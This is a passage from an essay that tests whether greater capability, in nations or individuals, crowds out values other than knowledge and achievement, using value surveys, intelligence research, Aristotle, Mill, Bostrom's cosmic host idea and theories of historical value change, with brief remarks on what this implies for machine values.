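|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Conservation | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Self-enhancement | Rise | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Self-transcendence | Fall | Rise | Rise | Fall |

The last column matches the prediction in all four rows, but these contain only two independent results, because Korotayev and colleagues placed openness and conservation at opposite ends of one scale, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence at opposite ends of another. On the second scale, a country cannot score higher on achievement without scoring lower on concern for others. Some of the correlations for Asia and North Africa were also only marginally significant. The strongest, 0.77 between openness and self-enhancement, excludes the most westernised Asian countries.

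Korotayev and colleagues consider two explanations for the regional difference. Self-enhancement may rise early in development and fall later, which would fit the low scores of Japan and Taiwan. Or civilisations may develop along different lines, which they think accounts for more of the difference. Neither explanation fits the crowding-out hypothesis well. If the first is right, self-enhancement weakens in the most capable societies, where the hypothesis predicts it should be strongest. If the second is right, greater wealth has no general effect on self-enhancement.

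The pattern among individuals is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. In *Relations between values vary with economic development*, Rudnev describes a study with Magun and Schwartz of about half a million people in some hundred countries. People who rated openness highly tended to rate self-enhancement highly too, while conservation went with self-transcendence. So people who prize new ideas often prize success too, and tend to care relatively less about tradition and other people's welfare. Age may explain part of this, since younger people in most countries score higher on both openness and self-enhancement.

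The relationship is reversed across European countries, where more openness goes with less self-enhancement. Both findings can be true, because a relationship that holds among individuals need not hold among national averages. For example, young Danes might be both more curious and more ambitious than old Danes, even if Danes of every age were more curious and less ambitious than Bulgarians. We therefore can't infer from the correlation among individuals how a whole society's values change as it grows richer.

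Trade-offs between values may be weaker in less developed countries. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* analyses 98 samples from the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2008. It measures how much people differ in preferring values of growth, such as self-direction, over values of protection, such as security. These differences accounted for 22% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002, but for less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia.

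These shifts occur within a ranking of values that is similar almost everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that people in most nations put benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top, achievement in the middle and power near the bottom. Answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries also showed more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most, with conformity the main exception. By contrast, the share of people who say that God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98%. Wealth is therefore associated with large differences in religion and tolerance, but achievement does not come close to replacing concern for other people.

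### Whether rich countries end up with the same values

If greater capability pushed every society towards the same values, countries should become more alike as the poorer ones catch up. The World Values Survey's announcement of its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes roughly this pattern, with humanity as a whole becoming more secular and self-expressive as people grow richer, better educated and longer-lived.

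Between 1981 and 2022, countries' answers became more different on 27 of 40 questions about values, in surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The gap grew mostly between rich Western countries and all others, and its growth has slowed in recent surveys.

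Some countries have become rich without following the change in values seen in other rich countries, which counts against the idea that rich countries are only moving first. Canada and Hong Kong both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 over those years, and Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew by half. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

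Countries with similar incomes have still tended to hold similar values throughout the past 40 years. But being richer made a country's values more distinctive in Europe and had no clear effect of that kind in Asia or Africa. This counts against the idea that all societies arrive at the same values as they get richer. It is only weak evidence about knowledge in particular, since the seven questions on which countries diverged most were about obedience, divorce, abortion, homosexuality, prostitution, euthanasia and suicide.

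If knowledge and achievement crowd out other values, they should weaken universalism, or concern for all people regardless of the group they belong to. The surveys suggest that universalism is higher in richer countries, at least outside Asia and North Africa, but word use in books suggests that it declined over time. In *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, Jetter (2024) measured the share of words about care and fairness in Google's books in six languages from 1800 to 2000, and subtracted the share of words about loyalty and authority. The difference fell by two to three standard deviations in every language, though it began to recover in English, French and Italian in the second half of the 20th century.

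Jetter also tracked causal words such as "because" and "effect" as a sign of reasoning. When these words became more common, words about care and fairness tended to as well. Words about loyalty and authority increased even more, which is why the balance fell. So reasoning did not displace moral language, although these counts, like other word counts, can't establish what people valued.

### American students' goals since 1966

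One survey has questioned similar groups of people, new students at American colleges, for six decades. *The American Freshman* (Eagan, Stolzenberg and colleagues, 2016) covers its first 50 years, in which more than 15 million students answered questions about their backgrounds, opinions and goals in life. The figures below, from the demographics blog Demo Memo (2019) and the magazine The Humanist, show the share of students who called a goal "very important" or "essential".

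| Goal | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a meaningful philosophy of life | 86% (1967) | 48% (2017) |
| Being very well off financially | 47% (1975) | 82% (2015) |
| Helping others who are in difficulty | 62% (2000, the lowest) | 75% (2015, the highest) |
| Raising a family | 71.5% (1969) | 71% (2017) |

Of the four, a philosophy of life is closest to an epistemic value, because it involves understanding the world and one's place in it. It fell the most while the United States grew far richer and more technically advanced. Family held steady and helping others reached a record, so there is no sign that other people mattered less. The figure for a philosophy of life had already dropped to 68% by 1975, so nearly half of the fall came in the first eight years, which also does not fit well with any simple link to capability.

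Financial success is a less obvious case. A student may want to be rich to be admired, which is close to Schwartz's achievement and power, or to pay for a house. College itself has also become a bigger financial worry. According to the personal finance magazine Money, the share of students who said cost was a very important factor in choosing their college rose from 16% in 1967 to 45% in 2015. Students who expect to need more money will rate financial success higher even if their ultimate goals haven't changed.

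The mix of students has also changed since 1966, when a larger proportion were white, male and from middle- or upper-income families, but this is unlikely to explain most of the rise in financial goals. Soler, Stolzenberg and Napier (2026), in *Understanding the Entering Class of 2025*, found that making more money was a very important reason for attending college for 79% of students whose parents had not been to college and 71% of the rest. Replacing every student in one group with a student from the other would change that figure by eight points, whereas the share of students who want to be very well off rose by 35 points.

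Recent results are harder to compare with older ones. So few colleges took part in the Higher Education Research Institute's *2024 CIRP Freshman Survey* (2025) that the institute did not adjust the results to represent the country. Money still appears to be students' top goal, though. Being very well off financially ranked first among both men and women in a survey discussed in Conversable Economist's *What are the objectives of first year college students* (2024).

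### What countries spend on knowledge

People's spending may not match the values they report in surveys, so it is useful to compare the two. According to official American statistics, spending on research and development rose from about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in 1960 to about 3.4% in 2023. Spending on health care rose from about 5% to nearly 18% over the same period.

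Research spending is also mostly for practical purposes rather than for understanding itself. In the United States, basic research, which has no particular use in view, receives around 15% of the total, or about half a percent of GDP. Most of the rest goes to developing products and processes. Americans aged 15 and over spend about five hours a day on leisure and sport, roughly half of it watching television, according to the government's time-use survey.

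Rich countries also differ greatly in how much they spend on research. Israel spends over 6% of GDP and South Korea about 5%, while Norway, which has a higher income per person than either, spends less than 2%. Israel's defence needs and South Korea's electronics exports are more likely reasons for their high spending than an unusually strong desire for knowledge.

Shares of spending can change a lot while values stay the same, as in the earlier example of an agent with a growing budget, so these figures don't show that Americans now care more about health and less about knowledge. An ageing population needs more care, which tends to become expensive compared with manufactured goods because it takes many hours of skilled work. A discovery, by contrast, needs to be paid for only once, and everyone can then use it. Someone who loves astronomy can read about new galaxies every evening for the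 price of an internet connection, so people can spend little on knowledge and still want it strongly.

### Why rankings have the opposite problem

Prices don't affect survey answers, but only because respondents give up nothing when they answer. A student can call every goal on the list essential. Ranking makes people choose between their values, but it doesn't show how much more they value one than another. Suppose someone's weights change from 50 for benevolence, 30 for self-direction and 20 for achievement to 36, 33 and 31. Benevolence has lost more than a quarter of its weight and achievement's weight has grown by more than half, yet the order is the same. The stable ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found could hide a change of this size. A tiny change can also reverse the order of two values with nearly equal weights, which would look like a major shift in a table of ranks.

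Neither method separates final from instrumental values. Among the 17,127 students whom Soler and colleagues studied in 2025, 80.5% said that learning more about things that interested them was a very important reason to attend college, and 80.3% said the same of getting a better job. The sample was not representative, but even a representative one would not show which students valued learning for its own sake. Students who would study the same subject even if it led to no job gave the same answer and paid the same fees as those who would drop it.

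## Evidence from comparing more and less able people

In this section, capability means intelligence, not wealth or technology. Comparing individuals is a more direct way to find out whether more intelligent people want different things. National averages can't show this because countries differ in so many other ways. Philosophers were comparing individuals in this way long before intelligence tests existed.

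### Aristotle's contemplative life

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks contemplation above every other activity. He argues that it exercises the intellect, the best part of a person, and that people can keep it up longer than any physical activity. The wise also depend less on others than the just do, since a just person needs someone to treat justly. Above all, people love contemplation for its own sake, because it produces nothing beyond itself, whereas politics and war aim at something further.

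Aristotle thinks that people who already know the truth spend their time more pleasantly than people still looking for it, so contemplation in this sense is different from research. An agent that cared most about novelty would not be living the life he recommends.

Aristotle's remarks about the gods come closest to the crowding-out hypothesis. He says it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, facing danger bravely, or giving away money, which leaves them only contemplation. So great power does remove the other virtues, but only because the gods face no dangers or shortages. They may care about courage as much as a soldier does. Humans still need food, health and company, and Aristotle expects the philosopher who lives among other people to act virtuously too.

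### Mill's test

John Stuart Mill turned the ranking into a procedure in *Utilitarianism* (1861). It has five steps:

1. Take two pleasures, such as reading poetry and drinking wine.
2. Find people who know both well and are equally capable of enjoying both.
3. See which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
4. If all or almost all of them prefer the same one, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides.
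5. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is a pleasure of higher quality.

Mill called it an "unquestionable fact" that people equally acquainted with higher and lower pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He thought that a fool who disagreed had experienced only the lower pleasures.

Mill's higher pleasures include those of feeling, imagination and the moral sentiments as well as those of the intellect. People who came to prefer them might therefore become kinder and fonder of music as they became more curious. They would lose interest mainly in food, drink and idleness, so Mill's claim is much narrower than the claim that knowledge displaces everything else.

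Preferring one thing also doesn't mean giving up the rest. Someone who would not give up reading for any amount of wine may still put down a book to have a glass with friends. Value weight measures how much wine or friendship this person would trade for one more hour of reading, and we can't infer that from their refusal to give up reading altogether. Mill could reply that he only meant to rank pleasures, but people who all ranked reading above wine could still spend only one evening a week on it.

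Another problem is that the judges differ from other people in taste as well as experience. Most people who know philosophy well kept studying it because they liked it, and those who found it boring never became judges. Judges selected this way would prefer philosophy even if studying it had never changed anyone's preferences. Experts in chess or beekeeping would favor their own pursuits for the same reason. The judges may also have little experience of the alternatives, such as sport or religious devotion. A defender of Mill can answer that some people have been deeply involved in both, or came to both by accident, and that only their preferences should count. This is a good answer, but there are few such people, and nobody has polled them.

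Mill knew that many educated people drift towards the lower pleasures as they get older. He replied that dull work and dull company easily destroy the capacity for nobler feelings, and that these people choose the lower pleasures only once they can no longer enjoy the higher ones. That is surely true of some of them, but as a general rule it makes the test impossible to fail, because anyone who prefers the lower pleasures is disqualified as a judge. One would have to check the capacity separately, for instance by seeing whether someone who has given up novels for television still enjoys a good novel.

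Schooling in rich countries is a rough test of Mill's claim, because nearly everyone has to study literature and science for about ten years. Americans still spend much of their leisure time watching television. This doesn't refute Mill, since school is a poor introduction to poetry and people are tired after work, but it does make his claim look doubtful.

### The values of gifted adolescents

Psychologists have used a questionnaire called the Study of Values to measure what very able young people value. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon based it on six human types described by the German philosopher Eduard Spranger.

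| Value | What the person cares about |
|---|---|
| Theoretical | Discovering truth, thinking critically and rationally |
| Economic | What is useful, practical and profitable |
| Aesthetic | Form, harmony and beauty |
| Social | Love of people, kindness, unselfishness |
| Political | Power, influence, renown and leadership |
| Religious | Unity, and a relation to a higher reality |

The theoretical value is as close to an epistemic value as anything that questionnaires in this field measure. Achievement has no scale of its own and is split between the economic and political values.

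In one part of the questionnaire, people must divide three points between two answers, and in the other they must rank four answers. The six scores always add up to 240, so one can rise only if others fall. The same is true of centred Schwartz scores, but those are calculated from raw ratings that researchers can go back to, and this questionnaire doesn't collect any.

Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) tested 203 adolescents in the top 1% of intellectual ability with the Study of Values questionnaire at age 13 and again 20 years later (*A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*). *Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities* (Achter, Lubinski and colleagues, 1999) cites this retest as evidence that such preferences are fairly stable from adolescence to adulthood. Its own sample was 272 boys and 160 girls, also in the top 1%.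 The theoretical value dominated all the others among the boys, while the girls had more balanced profiles with no clear favourite. The paper notes that earlier studies of gifted adolescents, including the 20-year one, found similar differences between the sexes.

So exceptional ability alone does not make people value knowledge most. The kind of ability might matter, since the boys scored much higher on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance test (591 against 526), and the girls scored slightly higher on the verbal part (461 against 445). But if more intelligent people generally tended to favour knowledge, that should have shown up in both groups.

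Ten years later, the researchers recorded what each student had studied at college. Those with degrees in mathematics, engineering or physical science tended to have had higher theoretical scores at 13, and lower social and religious scores, than those who had taken other subjects. This could reflect crowding out, though the questionnaire's fixed total would produce some of the contrast by itself. Values predicted the choice of subject better than ability did. SAT scores alone accounted for 10% of the variation between the three groups of subjects (science, humanities and other), values alone for 21%, and the two together for 23%. Adolescents of similar ability evidently differed enough in their values to end up in different careers. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) accordingly list strong theoretical values, along with mathematical talent and spatial ability, among the signs of a potential scientist.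 Such values help to identify future scientists only because not all gifted children have them.

These studies have no comparison group of less able adolescents, so they can't show that ability raised the boys' theoretical scores. Retesting the same people doesn't solve the problem, because between 13 and 33 people find jobs, marry and have children, and any of these could change their answers. *Work preferences, life values, and personal views of top math/science graduate students* followed 275 men and 255 women from age 25 to 35. Their work priorities changed, and some differences between the sexes grew and were larger among parents than among the childless. All of them had been outstanding students, so differences in ability are an unlikely explanation for these results.

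### Intelligence and personality

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for comparing people across the whole range of ability. It combines 272 samples, with a total of 162,636 people who took intelligence tests and filled in personality questionnaires. Personality traits describe what people usually do and enjoy rather than what they would give up, so they are not values. But several of the narrower traits, called facets, are close to the values in question.

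The last column below converts each correlation into the percentage of people with above-average intelligence who are also above average on the trait, assuming both follow a bell curve. With no correlation, this would be 50%.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Above average on both |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.25 | 58% |
| Openness to experience as a whole | 0.17 | 55% |
| Readiness to question accepted values | 0.16 | 55% |
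| Interest in art and beauty | 0.06 | 52% |
| Achievement striving | −0.02 | 49% |
| Warmth | −0.05 | 48% |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 48% |
| Compassion, in one questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |
| Compassion, in another | 0.01 | 50% |

Interest in ideas has the strongest link to intelligence, but the correlation is weak, at 0.25. Intelligence therefore accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the differences between people in this interest. People with an IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98% of people's, are on average more interested in ideas than about 69% of people. The five broad traits in the standard model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) together account for about 5% of the variation in intelligence, and all 30 facets of the most widely used questionnaire account for 16%. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation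 between openness and intelligence only from 0.17 to 0.20.

If the hypothesis were right, abler people should also care more about achievement, but there is no sign that they do. Achievement striving, which means aiming high and working hard, is practically unrelated to intelligence. Similar facets in two other questionnaires, productiveness and industriousness, have slightly negative correlations with it (−0.06 each). These figures may be misleading, though. Anglim and colleagues mention the idea that less able people compensate by working harder, in which case abler people could want success just as much or more but need less effort to get it.

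More intelligent people do not seem to care much less about others. These questionnaires allow someone to score high on everything, so negative correlations are not built in, and those that appear are tiny. Even their direction depends on the questionnaire. Altruism's correlation with intelligence is −0.07 in one and −0.01 in another, and compassion's is slightly positive. More intelligent people are a little less gregarious (−0.08), but people can want to socialize less without caring less about their friends. More intelligent people are also very slightly less attracted to wealth and luxury.

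Interest in ideas correlates about equally with acquired knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence (0.27), and with reasoning about unfamiliar problems, or fluid intelligence (0.25). If the weak link between ability and curiosity arose mainly because curious people study more and so do better on tests, the correlation with acquired knowledge should be clearly higher. Another possibility is that people like what they are good at. Learning would then be easier for more able people, but they would not give it more weight, and they might have enjoyed carpentry just as much if they had been gifted with their hands.

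Anglim and colleagues also looked for curved relationships and found little evidence of any, so curiosity does not seem to increase faster near the top of the human range. But everyone tested had a human brain and a human upbringing, so even a strong trend among them might not hold for minds beyond that range that are built differently.

### What schooling does

Education may explain part of the connection between intelligence and openness. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. If school also teaches people to like art and question tradition, it will raise their openness scores too. The personality data are compatible with this. Readiness to question accepted values correlates more strongly with crystallised intelligence (0.22) than with fluid intelligence (0.15),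 and so does interest in art (0.12 and 0.06).

Comparing graduates with other people doesn't establish how much schooling changes values, because people choose what to study and for how long. Among the gifted adolescents, future engineers already had different values from future nurses and teachers years before college.

Laws that force everyone to stay at school longer get around this problem, because the extra schooling doesn't depend on people's own tastes. Hungerman (2014), in *The Effect of Education on Religion*, compared Canadians who grew up under different school-leaving laws and found that an extra year of education made them about four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. So schooling probably weakens one traditional attachment. But it may do so by raising incomes, moving people to cities or introducing them to classmates of other faiths, and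 a census-style question about affiliation can't show whether a greater love of knowledge contributed.

### Whether agreement among abler minds would be evidence

Most of this evidence is against the claim that nearly all of the most able people put knowledge above everything else. Even if they did, whether anyone else should do the same would depend on why they agreed.

Suppose abler minds would have a 90% chance of agreeing that knowledge is the highest good if that were true, and a 30% chance if it were false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise their estimate to 75% on learning that these minds agree. But if abler minds like learning only because it comes easily to them, they would be just as likely to agree either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Agreement among more minds adds little evidence if they all have the same teachers or design, because they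 will also share the same mistakes. Competition could also leave only similar minds, whether or not they are right.

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the idea of deferring to more capable agents far beyond humans. He argues that the universe probably contains a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines or gods. These beings may share norms, either because advanced minds develop similar preferences or because they find ways to coordinate. In his view, humans would have reason to respect those norms.

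Some of these reasons are prudential, since powerful beings may reward or punish humans. Others are moral, but many of those concern only conduct. Bostrom compares humanity to a guest who follows the house rules, and to a passenger in a sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because the others asked. Their request gives the passenger a good reason to put up with the cold air, but no reason to start liking it. Similarly, humans could respect a civilisation that lived for mathematics without caring about mathematics any more than they do now.

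Bostrom also suggests that the host's norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what morality consists of. This would give the norms more authority, but it would also make their origin important. He allows that they might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. If a norm prevailed because its supporters had the most energy available, it is hard to see why its success should determine what is good.

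The best argument for sharing the host's preferences is that the host knows more. If there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants, Bostrom asks, why would humans be better at finding them than beings who surpass us in almost every other field of knowledge? That those beings might be wrong is a weak reply, because humans might be wrong too and have had less time to think.

A stronger objection is that preferring something is different from believing it is good. A brilliant chess player may prefer chess to medicine and readily admit that medicine matters more. The orthogonality thesis implies that a mind could know every moral fact and still want something else, and Bostrom notes that superintelligent beings may follow moral reasons only if they have moral motives. So the useful evidence would be what the host believes is good, not how it spends its time. On views that deny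 independent moral facts, there would be no such facts for the host to know better than we do.

Humans also have no access to the host's beliefs. Bostrom concedes that, without direct communication, we may be able to learn them only through our own moral thinking, though he thinks it helps to imagine an outsider's view. But imagining whether superior minds value knowledge above friendship mostly reproduces what the person already believed. Bostrom's own guesses have little to do with knowledge or achievement. He expects a good member of the cosmic community to be cooperative and modest and to respect what others want, and he suspects that trying to maximise anything too hard may itself be a fault.

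## Why human values changed, and which causes would act on other agents

Religion matters less in most rich countries than it did a century ago, and tolerance has grown. Whether a machine or another capable agent would change in the same way depends on why people changed. If people's values changed because they stopped going hungry, that cause wouldn't affect a machine that never goes hungry. But if people copied new values from one another, any agent that learns from others might change too.

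Most of the proposed causes were meant to explain changes in religion, obedience, tolerance and trust. Their effects on how much people value knowledge and achievement mostly have to be inferred.

### Scarcity and childhood

Ronald Inglehart's explanation is that people give priority to whatever they are short of. A hungry person thinks about food, while someone who has always eaten well can worry about free speech. He also argues that conditions in childhood and youth largely fix a person's priorities for life, so values change slowly, as people who grew up in security replace those who grew up in scarcity.

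The part about scarcity doesn't require any change in values, because an agent with fixed tastes that must secure a minimum of comfort will also spend more on knowledge as it gets richer, as in the worked example. The part about childhood makes this a theory of value change. It predicts that two people with the same income today will want different things if only one grew up in a famine.

There is good evidence that generations keep their differences rather than simply adopting the outlook of the day. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, grouped people in international surveys from 1990 to 2014 by their decade of birth. In 91% of the countries they tested, they found no sign that the gaps in religiosity between generations had changed from one survey to the next.

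But stable gaps don't show that childhood security caused them, because generations also differ in schooling, media and their parents' beliefs. Ageing could also produce stable gaps. If everyone becomes more religious at the same rate with age, the gaps between generations will stay the same even if every generation started out equally religious.

The scarcity mechanism could act on any agent whose wants can be satisfied. Humans eat until they are full and then turn to something else. A machine built to make as much steel as possible would never have enough steel, so getting richer would not free it to study anything for its own sake. The childhood mechanism requires values to form during one period and mostly stay fixed afterwards. Training an AI system is somewhat like that, but security matters to children because they fear hunger and danger, and nothing in training is obviously equivalent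 to those fears.

### Energy

Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* summarises the historian Ian Morris's argument that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. In his account, foragers have little control over their food supply, so they share when they have plenty and accept little hierarchy, though they tolerate some violence. Farming relied on heavy manual labour and inheritable land. Farming societies came to accept slavery, great inequality of wealth and strict control of women's sexuality, but they tolerated less everyday violence. Fossil fuels support large, mobile populations in cities. These populations object to political and gender inequality much more than farmers did and to wealth inequality somewhat more, and they tolerate very little violence.

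Energy use per person rose at each step, but acceptance of inequality rose and then fell. Someone who had seen only the move from foraging to farming would have wrongly predicted that using still more energy would bring more hierarchy. Any trend that people extrapolate from today's rich countries to far more capable agents could reverse in the same way. The theory also doesn't address curiosity or ambition.

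*Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* describes a statistical test of a related idea, which Morris and Baumard took part in. Higher energy use predicted the rise of moralising religions between about 800 and 200 BCE. These religions encouraged self-control and cooperation over getting rich. If energy use was the cause, one of the great increases in human capability made people more concerned with morality, which is the opposite of crowding out. It is still unclear how energy use might have had this effect.

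The main weakness of Morris's theory is that it compares only three kinds of society, and Morris treats each as a simplification that no real society matches. Individual examples are also open to dispute. Danaher suggests it was no accident that countries abolished slavery after industrialisation began, since machines reduced the need for slave labour. But for decades mechanised spinning increased the demand for cotton that enslaved people grew in the United States.

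Farming affected values through the work it required and the property it created. Machines don't bring in harvests or leave land to their children, so abundant energy would put different pressures on them. Morris's theory gives some reason to think machines' values would suit the way they get their resources, but very little reason to think those values would include a love of knowledge.

### Cities and schools

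The psychologist Patricia Greenfield traces the change to the places where children grow up. In a village, children learn mostly from relatives, by watching and helping, and will probably do the same work as their parents. In a city, they learn from teachers and books, deal with strangers and have to choose an occupation. This makes independence and novelty more useful to them, and obedience less useful.

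Greenfield's best evidence comes from a Maya community in Mexico, where she and her colleagues studied how girls learned to weave around 1970 and again about two decades later. In between, many families had moved from farming into trade. The second generation of girls learned with less guidance from their mothers and wove more novel patterns. These observations show the mechanism much more closely than her word counts from books, but one community can't show how common it is. The girls may also have woven novel patterns because they sold better.

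In *Quantifying the scientific revolution*, de Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard (2023) found a strong association between urbanisation and scientific output per person in Europe between 1300 and 1850. When they extended the study back to the Middle Ages, they found no significant association between scientific output and the number of universities.

The evidence on schooling is mixed. Hungerman's study of Canadian school-leaving laws suggested that an extra year at school makes people less religious. But when Ruck and colleagues compared countries across the 20th century, enrolment in higher education did not predict later secularisation. Both results could be right, because Ruck and colleagues' estimate was imprecise, with a standard error larger than the effect, and few people went to university for most of that century.

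This mechanism depends on a long childhood, a choice of occupation and a society that rewards independence, none of which a machine has by default. An AI system that learns from human text could still pick up the outlook of city dwellers and graduates, because they wrote a large share of that text.

### Affluence and exploration

The explanation closest to the crowding-out hypothesis is that affluence makes people more exploratory. Baumard (2018), in *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the English of the 18th century were richer than any people before them and that this changed their preferences. He relies on Life History Theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, which holds that it makes sense to take what is available now when food is short and many people die young, and to plan, learn and cooperate when life is safe. Baumard thinks the human brain adapts to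 local conditions in this way, so affluence made people more patient, optimistic and trusting, less materialistic, and therefore more likely to innovate.

Even if this is right, it supports only half of the hypothesis. Exploration increases, but so does trust in other people, and the value that declines is material gain.

The study by de Courson and colleagues is the best evidence for the account. They collected 22,943 biographies from Wikipedia, including those of 6,620 scientists. They estimated each person's contribution from the length of the article, how many languages it appears in and how many other articles link to it, then divided each country's total score by its population. The Netherlands led in science per person in the 17th century and England in the 18th. Each was then at its richest for the period studied, with a growing economy. Italian science declined after the mid-17th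 century, as the Italian economy stagnated. In the Muslim world, science peaked around 1000 and was in decline by about 1150. Cities and incomes there had begun to shrink in the 11th century.

Literature, painting, music and philosophy flourished in the same places and periods as science. Active parliaments and ascetic religion were also associated with scientific output. If a love of knowledge crowded out other values, we would expect at least some of these to be weaker where science was strongest. But this is a weak test, because art also rewards novelty, and the study did not measure how much people cared about family or comfort.

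A more basic problem is that scientific output doesn't show what people wanted. Baumard treats the spread of reading as a sign that people had become more patient. Haushofer (2019) replies in *Psychological origins of the industrial revolution* that they may have been just as patient before, and could now afford an education. In laboratory studies of poverty, researchers can keep economic conditions the same for everyone, so that any difference in choices comes from psychology, but historians can't do this for the 18th century. The objection applies equally to the Wikipedia data, because a rich country can support more astronomers and painters even if nobody cares more about stars or paintings.

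Other replies question the facts. Varnum and Grossmann (2019), in *The wealth→life history→innovation account of the Industrial Revolution*, tested the proposed sequence on data over time and found limited support. Living standards tended to rise before innovation did, but innovation also tended to rise before living standards. Stephenson (2019), in *Timing is everything*, considers the historical measures of wealth increasingly fragile. *The other angle of Maslow's pyramid* (2019) describes many innovations by people living in scarcity, who had almost nothing to lose by trying something new. Tainter and Taylor (2019) doubt that humans have a general propensity to innovate, and attribute the Industrial Revolution to cheap energy and transport. They allow that Baumard's idea may help explain why innovation speeds up when energy is abundant.

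If Baumard is right, the response to affluence is a product of human evolution, and a machine would have it only if its designers built it in or training happened to produce it. Designers might well build it in, because experimenting is less risky for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. But that agent would explore as a means to its other goals, so it would have no reason to continue once it expected to find nothing useful.

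### Whether wealth or values came first

Inglehart, Morris and Baumard all assume that material conditions changed first and values followed. Ruck and colleagues tested this order for the 20th century. There were no international values surveys in 1910, but some people born around then answered surveys in the 1990s. If people keep most of the values they form when young, these answers are a rough record of their generation's values. Ruck and colleagues used them to estimate each country's values decade by decade, then compared the estimates with the country's historical income.

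They then predicted each country's secularisation and income from its earlier levels of both. A rise of one standard deviation in secularisation predicted about $1,000 more income per person after 10 years, $2,800 more after 20 and $5,000 more after 30, in 1990 dollars. Income did not predict later secularisation. An extra $10,000 per person went with a change of −0.02 standard deviations after 20 years (standard error 0.03), so the true effect is probably between −0.08 and +0.04. Even at the top of that range, a country that stayed $10,000 per person richer than its neighbour for a century would become only about 0.2 standard deviations more secular.

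However, economic growth may have come from tolerance rather than from reason displacing faith. When Ruck and colleagues added tolerance of things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality to their analysis, tolerance predicted growth and secularisation no longer did. They suggest that tolerant societies let more people, especially women, take part in the economy.

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, extended the work to more measures of development.

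| Earlier change | What it predicted later |
|---|---|
| Secular-rational values | Income, secondary schooling |
| Cosmopolitan values, such as trust in outsiders | Democracy |
| Life expectancy | Democracy, secondary schooling |
| Secondary schooling | Income |
| Income | None of the others |
| Democracy | None of the others |

No measure of development predicted a later change in values. The result for life expectancy is particularly hard to reconcile with Inglehart's theory that security changes values, because a long life expectancy is one of the most direct signs that a country's people are secure.

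The wealth-first accounts may still hold in a weaker form. *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development* (Ruck, 2019) separates slow, lasting change between generations from "opinion change", which is fast, temporary and affects people of all ages. The order described above holds for change between generations, but a boom or a slump could still alter what people say for a few years.

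If the order is right, the hypothesis reverses cause and effect. The unusual values of rich countries, or something that came with those values, would have helped make the countries rich, and growing wealth would not have caused the lasting changes in values that these surveys record. The human pattern would then be a poor guide to machines, because engineers can make a machine more capable without first giving it the values that helped human societies develop.

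One reason for caution is that Welzel, using a different method, found influence in both directions. In his analysis of 49 countries, described in *Cultures and Persons*, greater wealth predicted a later rise in "emancipative" values, which emphasise freedom of choice and equality, and these values predicted a later rise in wealth. Another reason is that neither study's early figures are direct measurements. Welzel had to fill gaps in the early data by extending each country's later trend backwards, and Ruck and colleagues had to treat the memories and habits of old people as evidence about the past.

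A third factor could also have changed both values and income, but affected values sooner. Ruck and colleagues think technology is unlikely to be that factor, because it is hard to imagine religion responding to it faster than income does. I find this unpersuasive, since radio and contraception changed daily life within years, while factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity.

Secular-rational values also differ from a love of knowledge. In the 2020 study, they combine weak religion, political activity, respect for individual rights and low "prosociality", which includes a weaker sense of duty to pay taxes. This pattern is a correlation among survey answers, none of which measures curiosity. So although the low prosociality looks a little like crowding out, it can't show that an interest in knowledge weakened people's sense of duty.

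These results are compatible with the finding that science followed wealth in early modern Europe, because that study measured scientific output before 1850 and this one measured attitudes in the 20th century. Wealth may pay for science without changing what people care about, as Haushofer suspected.

### The belief in progress

If values can change before wealth does, ideas may have changed them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that between about 1500 and 1700 a small group of European thinkers came to believe that people could improve their lives by studying nature and sharing what they found. They wrote to each other across borders in a network known as the Republic of Letters, where a useful discovery could make a person's reputation. Their belief spread by persuasion and example to inventors and manufacturers.

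The growing use of words about progress in 18th-century English books fits this account, and so does the way values have spread since. Ruck and colleagues found that secular-rational and cosmopolitan values are strongest in western Europe and in countries with close ties to it. Countries where a larger share of people have ancestors from Germanic-speaking Europe score higher on these values. Ruck and colleagues treat ancestry as a sign of shared language and customs, which help ideas spread. Japan also scores high, so European ancestry isn't necessary for a country to hold these values.

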